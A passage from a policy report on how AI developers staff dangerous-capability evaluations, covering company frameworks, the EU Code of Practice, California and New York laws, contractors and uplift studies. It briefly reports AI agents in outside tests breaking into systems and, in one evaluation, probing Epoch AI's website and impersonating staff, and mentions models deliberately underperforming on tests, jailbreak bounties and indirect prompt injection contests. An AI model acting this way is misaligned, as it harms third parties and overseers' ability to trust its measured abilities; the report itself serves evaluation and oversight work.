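The best-known harm from Grok in this period was users making sexualized images of real people, including minors. Dangerous capability evaluations would probably not have caught this. The Washington Post reported that staff at X, Musk's social network, had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could allow it. Preventing such images is mainly a job for content moderation and safeguards staff, so hiring many biology and cyber evaluators would not necessarily prevent a similar scandal.

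### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework, and both were among the twelve METR counted. Neither company is in the Index, which makes their testing harder to compare with that of Meta and xAI.

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018, six years before the Seoul commitments, as part of its security work. When it promised red teaming for severe threats, it already had staff who attacked AI systems and could take on the new task. Security staff are well suited to cyber evaluations and to looking for ways around safeguards, but less suited to judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct, so a company that relies on them still needs biologists.

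A team like this is also easy to miscount. A security red team may spend much of its time checking whether an office assistant leaks private documents, which is useful but does not test for dangerous capabilities. Counting the whole team as evaluation staff would overstate how many evaluators Microsoft had before it had a framework. If the count included only people hired after the framework, it would miss existing staff whom Microsoft reassigned.

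Both companies also sell other developers' models. Microsoft has long offered OpenAI's, and Amazon offers Anthropic's. The original developers test those models for dangerous capabilities, so Microsoft and Amazon can reasonably employ fewer evaluators than their AI sales would suggest. They still need evaluators for the models they train themselves, such as Nova Premier, which Amazon tested against its framework in 2025.

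### China and other countries

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax later. By December 2025 none had published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

Z.ai is the only company in the Index that put a number on its safety staff. In 2025 it reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and declined to describe their work. In 2026 it reported "10+" in a single Safety Center. These figures don't show whether its safety staff shrank, because the first included post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's abilities as well as its behavior. The Safety Center's staff work on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around the model's restrictions, so it is unclear whether any of them are evaluation staff.

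Z.ai's answers about its framework also conflict. In 2025 it described the framework as published and partly in effect, but in 2026 it said it had not published one. Its reported emergency measures are more substantial, and include a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours and at least one live drill in the past year.

Alibaba made no promise at Seoul, yet the Index credits both its Qwen team and its security team with safety work. This suggests that companies can form safety teams without making voluntary promises. Reviewers raised the grades of Alibaba and Z.ai slightly for having dedicated safety teams. Neither company reported a proper assessment of biological or cyber risk for its model in the Index, so these teams apparently work on other problems or test without publishing the results.

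Chinese law gives companies reason to hire for those other problems. Providers must file information about their algorithms, assess security before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of their training data. No binding national rule covers assessments of frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A draft standard in Shanghai lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but the specific capability test it describes is for cyberattacks. National guidance recommends but does not require regular safety testing, and it mentions loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A Chinese developer could therefore employ a large compliance staff without having anyone who tests for dangerous capabilities.

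Some of this testing happens outside the companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has evaluated Chinese and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. One laboratory can compare many companies' models on the same tests, so each company doesn't have to build its own. Its results are less useful for release decisions if it tests models only after they are public, or if it cannot get versions without safeguards. Developers that rely on it would also have few staff who could interpret a bad result.

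Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada published frameworks. Mistral, the leading French developer, came last in the Index, and reviewers said its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. Under the Seoul text, companies should assess how close a model is to a threshold. Mistral has published no such assessment for Mistral Large 3, though it may sincerely believe that its models are not dangerous enough to need one.

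### Did the promises bring evaluators?

At first sight, the Index supports the view that frameworks led more companies to do real testing. All five companies with a framework reported biological and cyber tests on their flagship models, while none of the four without one reported a proper assessment of either risk. Signing the Seoul commitments without having a framework made no visible difference, since Z.ai and Mistral had signed and reported little more than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not.

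However, testing could also have led to the frameworks, because a company that already has testers will find a framework easier to write. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all testing before Seoul, so Meta and xAI are the only companies in the Index that might have published a framework because of Seoul and then built up their testing. Meta now has named teams and detailed results, while xAI had only two or three safety staff when it produced its framework and model card. The Seoul commitments may have helped Meta's evaluators get resources, but xAI was able to publish the same kinds of documents without building a comparable team.

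Staff numbers from before and after each framework would be a better test. The five companies that answered the 2026 survey had all signed the Seoul commitments, which promised some transparency about resources. The survey asked for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team, and only Z.ai gave one. A total for each team would hardly help a competitor copy a model or an attacker misuse one, so the exceptions in the Seoul text are a weak excuse for withholding it. The number of employees is an incomplete measure of capacity, because small teams can also pay contractors to run tests, but it is still worth publishing.

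The pressure to hire may have weakened since then. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, but its promise not to release a model with intolerable risks makes no exception for competitors' actions. If a company can now release such a model because a competitor has, a shortage of evaluators is less likely to delay a launch, and managers have less reason to fix it.

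## Laws that require evaluations, and the staff hired to comply

The 2023 White House promises and the Seoul commitments let each company decide how much testing was enough. Three laws limit that freedom. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027.

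All three make companies report on their testing, but only the EU's rules cover evaluators' qualifications, time and resources.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
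| Companies with the fullest duties | All providers of such models, with simpler rules for small firms | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Testing | Evaluate each model to a state-of-the-art standard | Publish a framework and follow it | Same, with a framework that goes into detail |
| Rules on evaluators' skills, time and resources | Yes | None | None |
| Results | Full report to the regulator | Public summary with each new model | Same as California |
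| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the EU expects of evaluation teams

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Companies may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

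The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the duties that concern evaluators. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or narrows the rules, companies far behind the leaders may need evaluators too.

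The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. A person can demonstrate either kind of expertise with a relevant PhD, recognized publications, equivalent experience, an established evaluation method they developed, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. A biologist who has never trained a model could therefore qualify, but the team would also need someone who had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already recruiting for both kinds of expertise.

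*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to "overly detailed credentials" in a draft of the Code and argued that people with diverse expertise can run evaluations. The final Code lists qualifications only as indications, so a company can justify a team that lacks them.

The Code is more specific about time, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods to design or adapt a test, fix it, run it and analyze the results. Google's evaluators found with Gemini 1.5 Pro that a few weeks can make a large difference.

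Evaluators must also have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its reasoning and internal workings. They must be as skilled as likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and must reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms on tests.

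The Code also requires "adequate staffing" but gives no number, a weakness it shares with the "sufficient resources" promised at Seoul. But under the Code, companies must tell the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, what resources they gave their internal evaluators. The AI Office could therefore learn how many people tested a model even when the public cannot. Companies normally have to bring in independent evaluators in addition to their own, so they cannot comply just by contracting the work out.

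### Who is responsible for the risk

The Code's model arrangement separates the people who create a risk from those who check it. The heads of research and product manage the risks of their own work. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also be responsible for research or products. A board committee oversees the process, and an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate. Companies may choose a different arrangement, but those that adopt this one are presumed to comply.

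OpenAI's 2026 reorganization gave Mia Glaese a title that combines research and safety. To match the Code's model, OpenAI would need a different executive to monitor risk. Google moved some evaluators to its global affairs division, which fits that model better, but it must still give anyone who tests its models the access and information that some of those evaluators feared losing.

Boards and top executives must also check whether people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A head of evaluations whose manager refuses to approve new hires can cite this duty when appealing to top executives or the board.

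### The work behind one EU model report

Before releasing a covered model, a company must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The table breaks the report into tasks. The Code does not assign most of these tasks to particular professions, so the last two columns are estimates.

| Task | Who would mainly do it | Evaluation staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks and write scenarios of how harm could happen | Biologists, security specialists and other threat modelers | Yes |
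| Build or adapt tests | Scientists and software engineers | Yes |
| Draw out the model's abilities and run the tests | Machine learning researchers and engineers | Yes |
| Attack the safeguards | Red teamers and safeguards engineers | Some |
| Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be | Risk analysts and scientists | Some |
| Describe the model's design, training and uses | The engineers who developed it | No |
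| Describe how the company protects the weights | Security engineers | No |
| Choose outside evaluators and agree on terms | Program managers and lawyers | No |
| Justify the decision to release | Executives, advised by evaluators and lawyers | No |
| Assemble the report and record later changes | Report writers and lawyers, with evaluators | Some |

Evaluators must write some of the report themselves, because a lawyer can check it for trade secrets but cannot explain why a test is valid. For each relevant test, the report must explain how staff ran and scored it and how they drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of the test's inputs and outputs.

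The Code requires every company to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If three people spend 20 business days testing for each, one round takes 240 person-days, or just under one full-time equivalent (FTE) for a year. A company with four major releases a year would need almost four FTEs. This estimate is rough because it assumes a team of three and leaves out inventing new tests or running an uplift study, which would take much longer.

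The Code's minimum of four FTEs is about a quarter of the size of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team as of September 2025, so it would not force Anthropic to hire. But xAI's whole safety team was smaller than that for most of 2025. The Code is therefore more likely to create evaluation jobs at companies that started late than at the leaders.

Between launches, a company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, is no riskier than one already assessed, or will have a more capable successor within a month. It must also run lighter tests at chosen points during development. These requirements give evaluators some of the steady work that Anthropic's original three-month timetable provided.

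### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

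*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of models. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. These can go in a system card, so companies that already publish good system cards have little to add. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

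Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, so xAI cannot avoid the full duties by being a small part of SpaceX. A startup below the threshold only has to publish basic facts about a frontier model and report serious incidents.

For evaluators, the main weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes its own standard. A company's framework could require only a few automated tests, which two people could run. The company may later weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

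New York's law is now very similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

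They also dropped a requirement that developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes this requirement in the earlier version, but the transparency and reporting duties in the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, do not include it. Keeping those records would have taken evaluators' time, but it would also have made weak tests easier to expose.

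The final text adds some administrative work. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, name three contacts for officials, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The contacts are more likely to be compliance staff than evaluators.

Another bill, the New York State Senate's *S 10456* (2026), would address frameworks that commit developers to too little by having a state office set minimum standards. It was in committee in May 2026.

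### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU waited a year before enforcing its rules on these models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A separate amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but not the duties on the most advanced models.

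The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. Its questions, which lawyers cannot answer without help from technical staff, included how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

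The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). An open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. The letter urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

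The July breach fell outside the incident rules in California's SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, most incidents count only if they cause injury, death or catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

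Three weeks later The Midas Project said OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law. The group said the company had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) connects the subpoena to a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The department is also monitoring compliance across the industry.

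Federal policy could still disrupt the state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). States have continued to legislate anyway, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Ziosi and twelve colleagues still treated federal policy as unsettled and hoped that California's experience would inform it. SB 53 lets companies meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state approves one.

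### Signs of hiring

The clearest signs of new work involve lawyers, policy specialists and regulators. Mätzler's law firm represents AI providers in dealings with the EU, and he lists appointing a representative among the preparations the AI Office expects. According to the author notes to *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The notes do not describe their new jobs, but people who advise on a policy report are more likely to have moved into policy or compliance than into testing.

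Regulators also need evaluators. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the AI Office also recruits from developers, the law will increase demand for evaluators, and developers will lose some of theirs.

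It is hard to tell from a job advert whether a company hired someone to comply with the law, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks. When Google advertised for a scientist to work on risk modeling and governance under its framework, the job could have served the law, the company's own policy or both. An advert that names a law would be better evidence, but the job could still be mostly legal work rather than evaluation.

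Changes to companies' frameworks suggest that the law affects what evaluators do. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the Code named it as a risk, which probably created evaluation work. OpenAI covered the same risk in the governance framework it wrote to comply with the laws in California and the EU, but it plans to handle much of the risk by monitoring released models, which requires fewer evaluators.

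The size of the fines also affects how much a company will spend to comply. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would pay for one to three cybersecurity researchers at the salaries Anthropic advertised in 2026. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, which would pay for hundreds. The EU's rules therefore give a company a much stronger financial reason to fund evaluations, if it expects the Commission to enforce them.

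### Lasting budgets or more paperwork?

Supporters of these laws argue that they protect evaluation budgets when a company's priorities change. Leading developers have loosened their own policies, but they could not cancel a legal duty on their own. Competitors have the same duty, so a company gains less by cutting its testing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related case, arguing that mandatory transparency would hold companies to their safety commitments without setting rules that the technology would soon make outdated.

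This argument is stronger for the EU than for California. A California company that violates an ambitious framework can be worse off than one that promised little and kept its word. The complaint against OpenAI, for example, depends on OpenAI having promised to publish the missing assessments. Companies may respond by promising less, which would give their evaluators less legal protection.

Critics worry that evaluators will spend their time proving compliance instead of looking for new dangers. A fixed list of risks encourages staff to repeat tests that a regulator has already accepted. Companies can also copy the wording of good practice without hiring anyone. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template with sections on qualified teams and adequate resources, helps small companies write a framework, but they still have to find qualified staff.

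To protect exploratory work, the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and lets companies reuse assessments that still apply. Paperwork can also improve the tests, because evaluators who must show a regulator how they scored a model have a reason to check their work.

So far there is better evidence that these laws produce documents and legal work than that they secure evaluation jobs. The teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all predate the laws, and OpenAI reorganized its evaluators the same summer that EU enforcement began. But there is little sign that paperwork has crowded out discovery. OpenAI's staff built a new hacking test for Astra while both the EU and California rules were in force.

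Companies that had few evaluators before the laws are a better test of whether the laws led to hiring. By June 2026, ten months after the EU's duties began, Mistral had reported no dangerous capability tests on Mistral Large 3. If the systemic-risk rules cover that model and Mistral follows the Code, its report to the AI Office should describe the resources its evaluators had, though the public may see only a summary.

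## Outside experts and contractors who test models for developers

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness team, it relied heavily on outsiders. More than 50 experts from other organizations tested GPT-4 for the company in 2022 and 2023. The leading developers have since hired evaluators of their own, and the EU now normally expects independent testing as well, but they still pay outside people and firms to do part of the work. (Some nonprofits and government institutes assess models without payment, as a check on developers rather than as part of their labor force.)

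### Why developers buy tests

Developers need some kinds of expertise too rarely to employ the people who have it. Since 2018, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same RNA design exercise to 57 people from the top of the US job market for biologists who use machine learning. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5 with this group, which no in-house team could have assembled between two model launches.

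Demand for testing also comes in bursts around model launches. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's hacking skills, ability to plan laboratory work, capacity for long independent tasks and tendency to deceive. An outside firm can move to another customer after the launch, while an employee stays on the payroll. Outside testers also make a company's findings easier to believe, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the reasons for using them.

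Nuclear weapons are a special case because much of what a tester needs to know is secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Officials with security clearances could judge answers that Anthropic's own staff had no way to check. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

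After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. The company's Policy and Safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmful conversations from harmless ones, and the agency checked its results on hundreds of invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. It did flag some harmless conversations with real users, including ones about news from the Middle East.

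The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did the secret part of the work, and Anthropic's staff still had to turn the results into a safeguard. The arrangement also carried a political risk for Anthropic, because a developer can lose its only qualified nuclear testers over a dispute unrelated to testing. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2026 to stop working with the company's technology, and that the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic.

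### Experts on call

In September 2023 OpenAI announced a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it would not have to recruit new ones before each major launch. OpenAI (2023) listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety, and did not require experience with AI. The company would choose members for each project and pay them for their time, though the announcement gave no rate. Members would work under nondisclosure agreements, and some would work as little as five to ten hours a year.

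Under these terms, the number of outside experts is a poor measure of how much work they do. OpenAI used more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. If each had worked ten hours, the total would have been about 1,000 hours, or half of what one full-time employee works in a year. The real total may have been much higher, since they had access to the model for several months, but no one can compare their work with that of OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI publishes their hours.

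For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also had a panel of specialists do a more structured assessment than attacking the model. They devised their own biology scenarios and worked through them with a version of the model that answers every request. They then scored how much its advice would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores to check its own conclusions about novices.

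### Specialist firms

Several developers use Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, for hacking tests. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team worked with it on evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. In 2026, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. FrontierCyber, one of its three sets of tests, gives a model a goal to achieve on real, current software or hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

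Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could endanger real systems but that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own tests, however, had produced working attacks on hardened targets. The targets may have differed, or OpenAI's testers may have had more time and computing power. Either way, a company that relied only on Irregular's tests might have assigned the model a lower risk level.

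In biology, the best-known supplier is SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, some with images. Virologists average 22% on it, and Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026. Virologists had to write the questions, but a developer's engineers can rerun the test on every new model at little cost. Once models score more than twice as high as experts, another high score adds little information, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting results from a different SecureBio test, on evading the screening that DNA suppliers use.

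### Contests and data-labeling companies

Gray Swan, an AI security company, holds public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. By late 2026, it had held 19 and collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company reuses attacks from the competitions to test other models. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new version focuses on AI agents and offers $300,000 in prizes.

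A contest draws far more attempts than the organizer could afford if it paid testers by the hour. It is best suited to finding holes in safeguards, because anyone can see whether a trick has worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a Gray Swan evaluation used in this way, alongside tests by OpenAI's own automated attacker. It covered indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in material the agent will read. By contrast, measuring how much a model knows about growing a virus requires a controlled setting and an expert to mark the answers.

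OpenAI restricted entry when the subject was more dangerous. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), open only to vetted applicants, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry.

Data-labeling companies, which supply developers with people to write and grade training examples, have also moved into red teaming. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the method at one of them, Scale AI. Its testers score the danger of a request and of the reply separately, and cybersecurity experts judge the programs that a model builds. On 1,849 prompts, the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model. The post also promotes Scale's services, so it is better evidence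 of how these companies work than of how much testing developers buy from them.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study needs more people than any other kind of evaluation. The largest public one in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Active Site, a research organization, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but not AI tools. The 77 in the second could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

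All participants had a four-hour lesson in using language models before they were randomly assigned to the two groups. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

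*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference on its main measure, completion of the three central tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference between the groups in growing cells just missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when its members did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

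The result is weak evidence that the models were harmless, but stronger evidence against a very large effect when beginners use mid-2025 models. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished in either group that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Stronger models were released before the results were published in February 2026, so a trial on this scale can help a developer correct its assumptions but takes too long to guide a launch decision.

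Active Site designed and ran the trial. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, funded it. Each funder had one representative on the advisory board and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. None of the authors worked for a developer. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, or roughly 11 full-time equivalents. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had 11 people in December 2024.

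Some studies need fewer people because the work takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices. Ten from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience worked on longer tasks.

#### Smaller trials before a launch

Anthropic has used much smaller groups to get answers in time for a release. For Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model on a novel chemical agent, while three others had only the internet. In a separate biology trial, five teams each combined a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Outside specialists graded the results. The chemists with the model did significantly better than those without it, though the control group was very small. The biology teams reported moderate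 to high uplift at most steps, but none produced a plan without critical gaps.

An exercise with a contractor, Frontier Design, had more influence on Anthropic's conclusions. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three nonspecialist pairs beat every specialist pair on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but decided that the model had not crossed that threshold.

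In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of work apart. With only five or six pairs in each exercise, one unusually good participant could change which group did better. Neither exercise had a group without the model, so the main evidence of the model's effect was the graders' and participants' opinions. The June graders thought the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

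### Who does what in a system card

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The table shows how it divided the biology work for Mythos 5.

| Part of the assessment | Outsiders | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them | Ran them on the model |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote it | Ran it on the model |
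| RNA design exercise | Dyno supplied the human scores and graded the answers | Ran the model eight times |
| Expert red teaming | A Deloitte panel probed the model | Ran a panel of its own |
| Crop disease exercise | Frontier Design took part in running it, and independent experts graded it | Supplied the model and weighed the result |
| Conclusion about risk | Gave evidence | Subject experts wrote the analysis, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided |

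Outsiders mostly contributed tests and judged particular answers. Anthropic did the repeated runs itself, which need access to its computers, and decided what all the evidence meant.

OpenAI and outside assessors divided the work differently when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few organizations outside the big developers have the equipment to test this, so OpenAI's staff ran the experiments and asked outside assessors to review the method. The review took several weeks. Staff prepared results for the reviewers, changed the experiment in response to some of their suggestions, and recorded their reasons for rejecting others.

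### Do contractors replace staff?

Outside experts and contractors replace some in-house staff. Without SecureBio, each developer would need its own virologists to write test questions. Bought or borrowed tests can also let a company operate with very few evaluators, as xAI did in 2025. Developers also rely on outsiders for short-term work, since none would hire 153 novices as employees for a single experiment.

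Contracts with outside testers also create work for a developer's own employees. They have to decide what to ask for, prepare a version of the model without refusals, keep it secure while outsiders use it, and reconcile the testers' findings with the company's own. Much of this work requires people who understand evaluations, although a program manager can handle the contracts.

Irregular was the outside partner in the tests that led Anthropic to search its transcripts for break-ins by Claude. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with the firm, and the same problem had affected Google, Meta and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers in late July 2026, but they disclosed the problem separately over seven weeks. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if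 there were more* that in early August the firm would not say whether other clients were affected.

When developers share a supplier, they don't each have to build the same test, but the supplier's errors affect all of them. Irregular is not the only outside evaluator to have had trouble with containment. In October 2026, agents in an alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). Developers therefore need employees who can inspect a contractor's test environment before they connect a model to it.

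Developers can also shift testing back toward employees. Anthropic used both a Deloitte panel and its own panel to red team Mythos 5 in biology. It described the red teaming for Mythos 5.1 as internal and for the first time included its STEM Fellows, scientists already working at the company. This may be because Mythos 5.1 was a smaller advance, since Anthropic sometimes skips its most expensive studies when a model does not advance the frontier.

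Demand for expert judgment is likely to last. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, argues that some of Anthropic's most important evaluations have drifted from formal tests into "largely vibe checks" because models keep getting top scores on the formal ones. If so, developers will need more specialists to examine a model's work, either as employees or as contractors paid by the day.

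### Independence, access and pay

A developer chooses its contractors, pays them, and decides what they may publish. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but a firm that wants to test the next model still has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

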